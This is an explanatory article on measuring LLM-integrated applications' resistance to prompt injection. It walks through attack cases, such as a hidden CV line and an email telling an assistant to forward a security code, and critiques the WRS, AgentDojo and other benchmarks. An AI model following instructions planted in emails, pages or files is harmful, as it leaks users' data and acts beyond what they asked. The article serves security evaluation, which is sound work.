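# Testing LLM-integrated applications for resilience to prompt injection, and whether newer ones are more robust

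## What is prompt injection, and what makes one application newer than another?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the software follow the attacker's instructions when it should follow only its developer or user. That text may arrive through the chat box or in an email, web page or CV that the software reads. Such software is called an LLM-integrated application, and examples range from a customer-service chatbot to an assistant that manages a mailbox and calendar.

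Security researchers have described prompt injection since 2022, and developers have released several generations of models and products in that time. Whether the newer ones resist it better depends on what counts as resistance, how a test measures it, and which part of the product is new.

### The parts of an application

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes four components: the user, the application, the model behind it, and an external resource that supplies data. The application joins an instruction to the data, sends the result to the model as a prompt, and returns the model's response. In the paper's running example, a hiring manager uses a tool to ask the model whether an applicant has three years of experience with a piece of software, and the data is the text of the applicant's CV. An applicant can add a line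 in white letters on a white background. The hiring manager can't see the line, but the tool includes it when converting the PDF to text, and it can change the model's answer from "no" to "yes".

In their notation, *s* is the instruction, *x* is the data, ⊕ joins two strings and *f* is the model, so the normal response is *f(s ⊕ x)*. The attacker cannot change *s* but can replace *x* with a compromised version, *x̃*, which combines the original data with the attacker's own instruction and data. The model then returns *f(s ⊕ x̃)*. By their definition, the attack succeeds when the application accomplishes the attacker's injected task instead of the user's task.

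Current products have more parts than a CV screener. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation, and the user adds a request. Outside data comes in from documents, websites and mailboxes. Tools let the model take actions. The model writes a structured request, such as "send this message to this address", and the surrounding code, called the harness, carries it out. The vendor may add safeguards, such as filters that scan incoming text, limits on what each tool may do, and messages that ask the user to confirm an action.

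A user might ask an assistant with mailbox access to summarize the morning's unread mail. The harness assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with a call to the tool that opens the inbox. The harness runs the call and appends the result, five emails, to the prompt. Four are ordinary, but the fifth is from a stranger and contains a paragraph instructing the assistant to forward a security code from another message to an outside address.

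The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. If the model treats the stranger's paragraph as one more instruction, its next output is a call to the send-mail tool with the code in the body. A safeguard may still stop it: a filter could have removed the paragraph earlier, a rule may forbid mail to unknown addresses, or the product may ask the user first. If nothing intervenes, the harness sends the message. The model then writes the summary, and the user gets exactly what they asked for and has no reason to suspect anything. (Here the injected task happens as well as the user's task, which is why most later tests count both cases as a success for the attacker.)

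The attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security, which can make a weak model look safe. The model may never open the fifth email, or it may try to follow the stranger's instruction but get the tool call wrong. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a test environment with mailbox attacks of this kind, found that models with poor general performance often failed in the second way.

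### One stream of text

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate an English passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to drop the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when he added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had already used the term that May.

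Willison traced the problem to the way developers build prompts, by joining their own text to someone else's. Database programmers already knew a similar problem, SQL injection, in which a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. If the visitor types a command, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would also take instructions and data separately. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

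Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a model's input is a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way to predict the next token. Developers can label each stretch of text with its source and train the model to give some labels more weight. But the labels are also tokens, and other features of the text still affect how the model treats it. In a note on research into "role confusion", Willison reports that models identify who is speaking partly from the style of the writing. When the researchers reworded attack texts to look less like the expected format, without changing their meaning, the average attack success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%.

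On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning based on this point, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison with SQL injection misleads security professionals because it suggests that a complete fix exists and only needs applying. Detection, special training and marking data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and he advises designers to limit what it can do.

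This argument is about guarantees, so newer models could still follow injected instructions less often. If one model followed one injected instruction in five and its successor one in a thousand, the successor would still have no firm boundary between data and instructions. David C allows for this kind of progress when he says the best we can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks.

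### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the user. This is direct injection, in which user input overrides the developer's instructions. Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested it systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. They tried to make GPT-3 print a string of the attacker's choosing (goal hijacking) and reveal its hidden instructions (prompt leaking). Their best simple, handwritten attacks achieved goal hijacking in 58.6% of attempts and prompt leaking in 23.6%. The application's owner was the one at risk. In September 2022, for example, Twitter users got a recruitment company's automated account to threaten the president of the United States.

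Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect injection" for attacks in which a third party plants instructions in material that the application will later retrieve, and the user becomes the victim. They showed that the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser could pick up instructions from a web page even when the text was invisible to the reader. They also pointed out that an assistant able to both read and send email could pass an injection on to other users, like a computer worm. The line between direct and indirect injection is not perfectly sharp, because a user may paste text from an attacker's website into the chat box, where it enters as user input although the user did not write it.

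Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the two often occur together. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, as maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces them, prompt injection requires an application to join trusted text to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. However, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and Greshake and colleagues count circumventing content restrictions among the uses of prompt injection.

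A test that doesn't separate resistance to prompt injection from refusal of forbidden requests gives models credit for the wrong skill. The text of a request to forward an email is harmless, so a model can be very good at refusing forbidden requests and still forward the email to a thief. In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, GPT-3 printed a harmless string in 70.0% of attempts and a call to kill all humans in 49.3%, which suggests that part of its apparent resistance to hijacking was reluctance to print violent text.

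### Two numbers that belong together

Most tests report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the injected task. It needs a companion, utility under attack, which is the share of user tasks that the application completes correctly while an injection is present. Suppose that a tester runs the email assistant through 100 cases, each pairing one user task with one injected task, and gets these invented results:

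| | User task completed | User task not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected task carried out | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Injected task not carried out | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The ASR is 20% and utility under attack is 70%. The tester would also run the user tasks without injections as a baseline. If the assistant completes 85% of them, the attacks reduced its utility by 15 percentage points, in addition to the 20 hijackings.

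An assistant that did nothing would score a perfect 0% attack success rate (ASR). *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) measured an ASR of 4.24% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo. But the model completed only about 25% of the user tasks under attack, so the low ASR may be largely due to incompetence. Additional training lowered the ASR to 0.91% and raised task completion to about 32%, which is much better evidence of a real gain. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard lowered the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks the model completed without any attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

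Papers use the same terms with different definitions. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case towards utility under attack only if the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects, which would exclude the 12 cases in the top left of the table and give 58%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a case the full score if any of several attacks achieves the injected task and leaves the user's task intact. A high figure there can mean that the attacks are hard to notice, which is worse for the user. The definition of ASR has been more consistent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still uses it much as AgentDojo did, for the fraction of cases in which the agent executes the attacker's target action.

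### Three meanings of "newer"

The simplest comparison replaces the model in a product with a newer one and changes nothing else. Perez and Ribeiro did this in 2022 when they ran their attacks on successive versions of GPT-3. Goal hijacking succeeded in 30.5% of attempts against text-davinci-001 and 58.6% against its successor, text-davinci-002. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. These results are old and therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, but they show that more capable models are not automatically more resistant.

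A new release of an application may change the model, the system prompt, the tools and the safeguards together, and any of these can change its score on a prompt injection test. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, under the test's default system prompt. The recorded runs showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request left details open, so the experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. The original result applied to the model and the default prompt together, and a vendor who kept the model but rewrote the prompt could see attacks succeed.

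"Newer" can also mean a newer kind of product, with more tools and wider access. A prompt injection can make a translation service print the wrong sentence. In 2024 Anthropic demonstrated Claude Computer Use, which operates a desktop computer semi-autonomously, and Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had injected it using a web page with a plain request to download and run a file. The attack was about as crude as Goodside's, but it could do more damage. David C equates the potential damage with the worst that could happen if the attacker were given the tools directly.

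Wider access also gives attackers more chances. An older assistant might read one hostile document per task and follow it 10% of the time, while a newer one follows only 2% of hostile documents but reads twenty per task. If the outcomes are independent, the newer assistant follows at least one in about 33% of its tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰). That is more than three times the older assistant's rate, even though the newer model is five times as resistant per document. Conversely, a vendor can prevent the theft in the email example by removing the assistant's send-mail tool, even if the model is as easy to inject as before.

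## How does a weighted resilience score work, and what did its first comparison show?

The weighted resilience score (WRS) was an early attempt to give companies choosing a chatbot model a single number for how well each candidate withstands prompt injection. Yip, Esmradi and Chan (2024) introduced it in *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Assessing Resilience Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to attacks that could do more damage to the application's owner. In its first trial, on two models, the newer one scored far higher, and the researchers concluded that newer applications tend to be more resilient.

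### From a list of attacks to a score

Yip and colleagues first collected attacks from research papers, news sites and public collections of ChatGPT jailbreaks. Techniques in this literature include splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, disguising words, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and giving it a character to play. The researchers sorted the attacks by purpose into four groups: manipulated content (such as hateful or violent text), fraud, harm and destruction, and misinformation.

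They wanted only attacks that could still beat a current model, so they ran each candidate against a panel of five: ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo on Microsoft's cloud service, GPT-4, Google's Bard, and ChatGLM, a Chinese model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The relevance ratio of an attack is

RR = *a* / *b*,

where *a* is the number of models on which the attack succeeded and *b* is the number tested. The researchers set the threshold at 20%, or one model in five, and 115 attacks passed. Their wording leaves the rule slightly unclear. They require a ratio "above" the threshold, which would mean success on two models, but they also say that each attack should work on at least one.

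Each attack then needs a weight. The researchers send it to a model, take the response and ask a second model, ChatGPT, to rate that response from 0 (not applicable) to 5 (most impact) on several factors. The factors depend on the purpose of the attack. For fraud they include personalization, convincingness, consistency and fluency. For harm and destruction they come from DREAD, a scheme that security engineers use to rank threats to software, and include the damage done and the number of users affected. The average impact metric (AIM) is the mean of the ratings:

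AIM = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*_f) / *f*,

where *f* is the number of factors. A scam email rated 3, 5, 4 and 4 has an AIM of 4.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed on the next try. Yip and colleagues therefore ran each attack five times against the model under test. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0.7 and reset the application after each attack so that earlier attacks couldn't influence later ones. The attack success probability (ASP) is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, so with five tries it is always a multiple of 0.2. Yip and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether a try succeeded.

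The final formula combines the two measurements over all the attacks:

WRS = 100 × (1 − Σ(AIM × ASP) / ΣAIM).

The fraction is the impact that the attacks achieved, divided by the impact they would have achieved if every try had succeeded. Suppose that a test has only three attacks, with these invented results:

| Attack | AIM | ASP | AIM × ASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a rude remark | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
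| Write a false news story | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Write a convincing scam | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 9 | | 3.8 |

The attacks achieved 3.8 of a possible 9 points of impact, or 42.2%, so the WRS is 57.8. Without weights, the mean success rate is 60% and the resilience is 40. The weights add almost 18 points because this application best resists the most damaging attack. If it always wrote the scam and printed the rude remark only one time in five, its unweighted resilience would still be 40 but its WRS would fall to 22.2.

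A little algebra separates the two influences on the score:

WRS = 100 × (1 − mean ASP − cov(AIM, ASP) / mean AIM).

The covariance, cov(AIM, ASP), is positive if the more damaging attacks succeed more often and negative if they succeed less often. When damage and success are unrelated, it is zero and the weights make no difference. The WRS is therefore the attacks' unweighted failure rate, adjusted up or down depending on which attacks succeeded.

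### What the weights measure

There are good reasons to weight by severity. *When Reject Turns into Accept*, a study of language models that review scientific papers, rests on the same idea: *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) criticizes the plain attack success rate for treating all failures equally. An injection that slightly raises the rating of a borderline manuscript does less harm than one that gets gibberish accepted. Its Weighted Adversarial Vulnerability Score has three components: the size of the increase in the rating, the severity of any change in the decision, and agreement with human judgment. The first component is

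μ = max(0, *S*_adv − *S*_orig) / *S*_max,

where *S*_orig is the model's rating of the original manuscript, *S*_adv is its rating with the injection and *S*_max is the highest possible rating. If an injection raises a manuscript from 20 to 30 points out of 40, μ is 0.25. The change in the decision then matters separately, and moving from rejection to acceptance weighs far more than moving within the accepted range.

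This score measures how much worse the application's decision became compared with what it would have done without the attack. The AIM has no such baseline. It rates the text of a response regardless of what the application would have done with that text, and even a harmless letter can get a high rating for fluency or consistency.

Averaging the factors also makes the weights hard to compare between groups. The factors for manipulated content include hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. On those five, an extremely violent text with none of the other features is rated 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, for an AIM of 1. A fairly persuasive scam rated 4 on every fraud factor gets an AIM of 4, so it counts four times as much as the violent text, although nobody has judged it four times as damaging.

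A more serious uncertainty is which model writes the response that ChatGPT rates. Yip and colleagues describe the rating as a phase that comes before the attacks on the target application, which suggests that every application gets the same weights. But they also say that the evaluation prompt contains the response from "the attacked application". If that means the application under test, a refusal could get a rating near zero and the attack would drop out of the calculation. Suppose that, in the example above, ChatGPT rated a response in which the application refused to write the scam. The scam's AIM would be 0 instead of 5, the attacks would have achieved 2.8 of a possible 4 points, and the refusal would have lowered the WRS from 57.8 to 30. Two applications would also have different weights, so their scores would not be directly comparable. The mean ASP avoids this problem and is more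 reliable for comparing the two models.

### ChatGLM against Llama 2

Yip and colleagues applied the framework to a version of ChatGLM with 6.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion. The table gives their results. The last two rows are calculated from the mean ASP and the 575 tries per model (115 attacks, five tries each).

| | ChatGLM | Llama 2 |
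|---|---|---|
| WRS | 38.2 | 67.3 |
| Mean ASP | 68.87% | 33.91% |
| Successful tries out of 575 | 396 | 195 |
| Unweighted resilience | 31.1 | 66.1 |

The attacks succeeded about twice as often on ChatGLM as on Llama 2. Weighting raises ChatGLM's resilience by 7.1 points and Llama 2's by only 1.2, because ChatGLM's failures were more concentrated among attacks with low impact ratings. In the formula, the covariance is negative for both models and more strongly negative for ChatGLM. Weighting narrows the gap from 35.0 to 29.1 points, but Llama 2 is well ahead with or without it. The difference of 201 successful tries is too large to be explained by randomness in individual responses, even though five tries of one attack provide less evidence than five different attacks.

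Llama 2 resisted these 115 attacks better, but it is much less clear that it did so because it was newer, or that the result holds for LLM-integrated applications.

Yip and colleagues say they tested "applications integrated with" the two models, but they describe only the models and mention no system prompt, tools, outside data or vendor safeguards. Their four attack purposes also concern text that a model shouldn't write, so much of the test is a jailbreaking test by Willison's definitions. A WRS of 67.3 therefore doesn't show how often an email assistant built on Llama 2 would forward a security code to a stranger.

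The two models are also closer in age than the paper suggests. Yip and colleagues date their version of ChatGLM to 8 March 2022 and Llama 2 to 18 July 2023, a difference of 16 months. The ChatGLM date is almost certainly wrong. The model's developers, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), write in *ChatGLM* that ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, encouraged them to turn their base models into chatbots, and that they released the 6.2-billion-parameter version on 14 March 2023. That makes the real difference about four months.

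Comparing three generations of the same small model would have been a better test of whether age matters, because the developer would have been the same and the size nearly the same. Zeng and colleagues released the second generation on 25 June 2023 and the third on 27 October, both before Yip and colleagues published. When the comparison is between one model from each of two developers, the newer one has an even chance of scoring better if age has no effect.

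### A panel that included ChatGLM

ChatGLM was also at a disadvantage because it was one of the models used to select attacks for the test, and Llama 2 was not. An attack that succeeded against ChatGLM was therefore more likely to be included, while one that would have succeeded only against Llama 2 could not be.

The size of this bias can be estimated. Assume that an attack either works on a model or doesn't, that it works on each model independently with probability *p*, and that one success on the panel is enough. The panel rejects an attack only if all five models resist it, so the probability of admission is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. An attack that works on ChatGLM always gets in. By the definition of conditional probability, the share of admitted attacks that work on ChatGLM is therefore

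*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵).

Llama 2 was not on the panel, so if successes are independent, its rate stays at *p* whatever the panel's results. If *p* is 0.34, roughly Llama 2's measured rate, the probability of admission is 1 − 0.66⁵, or 0.875, and ChatGLM's rate becomes 0.34 / 0.875, or about 39%. Llama 2 would then appear more resistant by about five percentage points even if the two models were equally resistant, compared with a measured difference of 35 points.

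If admission required two successes, the bias is larger. An attack that works on ChatGLM then needs one more success among the other four models, and ChatGLM's rate becomes

*p*(1 − (1 − *p*)⁴) / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴),

which is about 50% for the same *p*. That would account for nearly half of the gap.

These figures assume that all five panel members were equally easy to attack. If the other four had been very resistant, most of the attacks would have been admitted because they beat ChatGLM, and selection would have raised its rate much further. Under the one-success rule, selection could raise ChatGLM's rate from 34% to the measured 69% only if the attacks worked on each of the other four about 6% of the time. That seems unlikely because some of the attacks came from collections of successful ChatGPT jailbreaks, but it can't be checked because Yip and colleagues don't report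 the panel's results.

Other factors reduce the bias. Some attacks tend to work on many models, including Llama 2, so selecting successful attacks also raises the success rates against models outside the panel. An attack may also have succeeded against ChatGLM by luck during selection. If so, it would do less well on the five later tries. And the panel's ChatGLM may not have been the model in the final test. Yip and colleagues cite the public website chatglm.cn for the panel member, and Zeng and colleagues write that they launched a 130-billion-parameter ChatGLM there on the day they released the small one. The two models have the same developer and similar training, so a weaker bias could remain.

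Experiments on ordinary language tests have found the same kind of distortion. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four collections of questions about language and common sense and removed the questions that a chosen model found easy. They did this with 18 different models as the filter and tested all 18 on the remaining questions each time. On one collection, most models originally scored 80% to 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Scores fell most for models derived from the same base model as the filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, even when the researchers left those related models out. The study measured accuracy rather than security, but anybody who builds a current attack set by trying attacks on particular models selects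 items in a similar way and faces the same risk.

Selection bias probably explains some of ChatGLM's poor score but, under the more plausible assumptions, not most of it.

### Size

Yip and colleagues give Llama 2's larger number of parameters as the primary reason for its higher resilience. They then describe this as "expanded training data", but parameters are part of the model, while training data is the text it learned from. Llama 2 had more of both. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report two trillion tokens of training text, against roughly one trillion for the small ChatGLM. But the two models differ in so many respects that comparing them can't show which difference made Llama 2 more resilient.

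Comparing sizes within one model family is more informative because the developer and generation stay the same. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested each model with 94 prompts and found large differences between sizes. The attacks succeeded on 62.8% of prompts for the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and on none for the four-billion-parameter version. For Alibaba's Qwen 3, the rate fell from 71.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to zero at four billion. Someone comparing an old one-billion-parameter model with a new four-billion-parameter one could therefore easily mistake a difference in size for a difference in age.

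However, all six models with three billion parameters or more scored exactly zero. Scores dropped sharply at nearly the same model size for several developers, which may reflect the prompts or the way successes were counted more than the models themselves. Most systems in use in 2026 are also far larger than these models, so the result is weak evidence about them.

Another test found the opposite tendency. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, hid instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to programming questions, then asked 25 models to work with that material. For the chat versions of Llama 2, the attack success rate was 15.0% at seven billion parameters, 16.8% at 13 billion and 18.7% at 70 billion. For Vicuna, another open model, it was 10.5% at seven billion, 12.9%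 at 13 billion and 16.2% at 33 billion. These increases are modest, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more parameters alone make a model resistant.

### The same pair in a different test

Yi and colleagues also tested the two models that Yip and colleagues compared, or close relatives of them, and the order was reversed. The attacks succeeded on 16.8% of cases for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and on only 5.3% for the small ChatGLM. The newer model did worse on all four kinds of text task:

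| Material containing the attack | ChatGLM, 6 billion | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.9% | 10.8% |
| Web pages | 0.6% | 12.5% |
| Tables | 2.7% | 11.6% |
| News articles to summarize | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Programming answers | 30.6% | 14.8% |
| All cases | 5.3% | 16.8% |

Llama 2 was more resistant on the programming task, so even within one benchmark, which model is more resistant depends on the material and the attacks paired with it.

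Incompetence, rather than good security, may explain much of ChatGLM's low overall rate. Across the 25 models, Yi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between attack success and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They suggest that more capable models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. ChatGLM was near the bottom of the Chatbot Arena ranking, and in its developers' own tests it solved 1.5% of a set of school mathematics problems.

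The benchmark compares two generations of the same model, which the WRS test did not. ChatGLM2 has the same developer and nominal size as ChatGLM, but its attack success rate was slightly worse, at 7.6% compared with 5.3%. It was also far more capable, solving 25.9% of those mathematics problems. This pair is a closer test of age than ChatGLM and Llama 2, but a difference of about two points between two small models from 2023 is weak evidence for any general rule.

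### Training to refuse

The two tests are easier to reconcile if the WRS mostly measured how readily a model refuses to write harmful text. Meta worked extensively on that ability. According to Touvron and colleagues, annotators wrote prompts intended to produce unsafe responses, then wrote safe responses for the model to imitate. Meta then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the safest of several responses and further training makes similar responses more likely. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, also tried to get the models to produce unsafe responses.

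This training overlapped closely with the attacks in the WRS test. The annotators covered crime, hateful content and bad professional advice, and their methods included role play, misspelling and false premises. Fraud is one of the four attack purposes in the WRS, and one of Meta's examples is a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, but the version trained with safety feedback refused.

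The small ChatGLM had simpler training. Zeng and colleagues say they trained it mostly on example responses and, for the first generation, largely wrote those examples themselves. They were only beginning to work out how to use human feedback.

The gap between the two families is similar for harmful requests that contain no injection. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) gave six models 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse. Three people judged the responses and found three harmful ones from Llama 2, the best result, and 85 from ChatGLM2, the worst. The ChatGLM model was a generation newer than the one in the WRS test, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But if the two families differ this much on direct requests, they will probably also differ on disguised ones.

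This explanation is still partly consistent with the original conclusion. Developers learn from earlier failures, and Yip and colleagues mention updated safeguards as a second reason for Llama 2's score. If the whole industry adopted better safety training over time, newer models would on average resist these attacks better. But two models released four months apart can't show a change over time. The difference in their scores is more likely due to what each developer chose to train for, and a newer model from a less careful developer could easily score lower.

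The WRS also doesn't penalize refusals of harmless requests, so an application that refused everything would score 100. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

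When Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt, Llama 2's full refusals fell to 14%, although the model itself was unchanged. Meta had by then stopped recommending that prompt, in response to criticism including theirs. Yip and colleagues don't report which system prompt they used, if any, or whether they tested the base model or the chat version. The low success rate of their attacks suggests the chat version. Without a measure of usefulness alongside the WRS, readers can't tell how many attacks failed because the model distinguished them from harmless requests and how many failed because it tends to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

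### Agreement with a belief as proof

Yip and colleagues also treat Llama 2's higher score as support for their framework, because Llama 2 was the newer model and the result fits "the prevailing notion that newer models tend to possess greater resilience". In their conclusion, they then present greater resilience in newer applications as a finding.

The argument is circular. If newer models are already known to be more resilient, a score that agrees is some evidence that the scoring method works, but it adds nothing new about those models. If the question is still open, the score needs independent support before anyone can use it to settle the question. By the same reasoning, a higher score for ChatGLM would have counted against the framework even if ChatGLM really had been more resistant.

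The researchers could check the WRS fairly without relying on any view about newer models. They could take one application, add a filter that blocks a known share of the attacks, and see whether the WRS rises by about the right amount. They could also ask security specialists to rank the damage done by a sample of responses and compare the ranking with ChatGPT's ratings.

Other scoring frameworks don't always reproduce the expected order. One combines the loss of performance under attack, compliance with safety rules, and how well the response preserves the meaning of the original instruction. It covered four models on five common language tasks, and GPT-4 came first, ahead of its successor GPT-4o. The framework's designers credit alignment and safety training more than size, but four models are too few to separate those causes. Neither this one reversal nor Llama 2's score proves whether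 newer models are stronger or weaker. But this framework would fail the validation standard of Yip and colleagues because it ranked the older model first.

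## How do benchmarks decide whether an attack has succeeded?

Yip and colleagues gave no rule for deciding whether an attempt had succeeded, yet the choice of rule can determine which of two models looks safer. Early benchmarks compared a model's written answer with an expected one. Once applications had tools, testers also had to check what the application had done. Some write programs that inspect the results, and others have a second language model read the record of the run.

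### Comparing answers with labels

Liu and colleagues measured how often an application does the injected task instead of the user's. They took seven language tasks with known answers, such as detecting spam, judging sentiment and correcting grammar. Each serves as both a user task and an injected task, giving 49 combinations. In one, the user wants to know whether a text message is spam. The attacker adds a second sentence to the message, with an instruction to judge that sentence's sentiment. The attack succeeds if the model responds with the right sentiment.

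Their benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, starts with two measurements of performance under no attacks (PNA). PNA-T is how well the model does the user's task, and PNA-I is how well it does the injected task when the prompt contains nothing else. The attack success value (ASV) is how well it does the injected task when the instruction arrives inside the user's data:

ASV = mean of *M*[*f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x̃*), *y*ₑ].

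Here *f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x̃*) is the model's response to the user's instruction and the compromised data, *y*ₑ is the correct answer to the injected task, and *M* is the scoring rule. For classification tasks, *M* is 1 if the response matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For summaries and grammar corrections, *M* is a similarity score between 0 and 1, so the ASV is not strictly a success rate.

A model that is bad at the injected task gets a low ASV even if it obeys every injection. Suppose that it judges sentiment correctly only 60% of the time. If it always follows the attacker, its ASV is still only about 0.60. Liu and colleagues therefore added the matching rate (MR), which replaces the correct answer with the model's own answer to the injected task alone:

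MR = mean of *M*[*f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x̃*), *f*(*s*ₑ ⊕ *x*ₑ)],

where *s*ₑ and *x*ₑ are the attacker's instruction and data. The obedient model now scores close to 1, right or wrong. Across ten models and all 49 combinations, the strongest attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and an average MR of 0.78, which suggests that the ASV understates how often models switched to the attacker's task.

The opposite error can occur when both tasks are of the same kind. If both are spam detection, the researchers pair a spam message from the user with a harmless one from the attacker, so the answer "non-spam" counts as a successful attack. But a model that ignores the attack and misjudges the user's message gives the same answer. If it misjudges 10% of such messages, its ASV will be about 0.10 even if no injection influences it. A tester can catch this by checking PNA-T, which reflects the same mistakes when there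 is no attack.

The MR also helps explain why larger models did worse. The correlation between model size and attack success was 0.63 for the ASV and 0.64 for the MR. Because the MR corrects for a model's ability at the attacker's tasks, its correlation should have been weaker if that ability were the only reason larger models did worse. The larger models in this group probably followed injections more readily, although ten models from 2023 are a small sample.

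### Checking what an agent did

Benchmarks for agents, meaning applications that act through tools, decide whether an attack has succeeded by checking the agent's actions. An email assistant, for example, can write a perfect summary while forwarding a security code to a stranger, and comparing the summary with a label would miss the theft.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers on attacks and defenses and compares how five benchmarks measure success. In InjecAgent (2024), the tester gives the model a simulated tool result that contains an attack, then checks whether the model responds with the function call the attacker wants. This test is quick, but it covers a single step and measures only the attack success rate, not whether the agent is useful.

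AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests an agent on a whole task. Debenedetti and colleagues built simulated environments, including a bank and an office, whose contents change when the agent uses a tool. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The model calls a file-reading tool, and the harness returns the bill along with an injected instruction to send money to the attacker's account. The model may then pay the bill, pay the attacker, do both or do neither.

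When the agent has finished, one program searches the account's transactions for a payment of the right amount to the account on the bill. Another searches for the payment the attacker wanted. The agent can't pass by claiming to have paid the bill, because the programs check only the transactions.

AgentDojo combines these checks into three scores: utility without an attack, utility under attack, and targeted ASR, which counts only cases where the agent achieves the attacker's specific goal. If an injection confuses the assistant so much that it pays nobody, utility under attack falls but targeted ASR does not rise. A tester who published only targeted ASR would therefore miss the disruption to the user's work.

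### What each kind of judge misses

Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward a security code to an outside address. A tester judges the assistant's behavior in three ways. A string match searches the assistant's final message for the outside address. A state check searches the outbox for a message to that address containing the code. A model judge reads everything the assistant wrote and did. The table shows the result each method would give for three invented runs.

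| What the assistant does | String match | State check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the code, then writes an ordinary summary | Misses the attack | Counts a success | Should count a success |
| Tries to forward the code but mistypes the address | Counts a failure | Counts a failure | Depends on its instructions |
| Quotes the address in a warning to the user and forwards nothing | Wrongly counts a success | Counts a failure | Should count a failure |

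How to score the second run depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone estimating losses should count the attack as a failure because the attacker received nothing, but someone testing whether the model distinguishes data from instructions should count it as a success, because only a typing error prevented the theft.

Wang and colleagues take the second view and criticize four of the five benchmarks, including AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Open-Prompt-Injection, for relying on strict yes-or-no criteria. They say these criteria miss attacks that work in substance but fail an exact check, which makes the ASR too low. They also object that a binary result can hide the fact that a defense stops the attack by making the agent useless. They want judges to examine the whole run instead of its final state. However, they don't measure how many successful attacks the existing checks miss.

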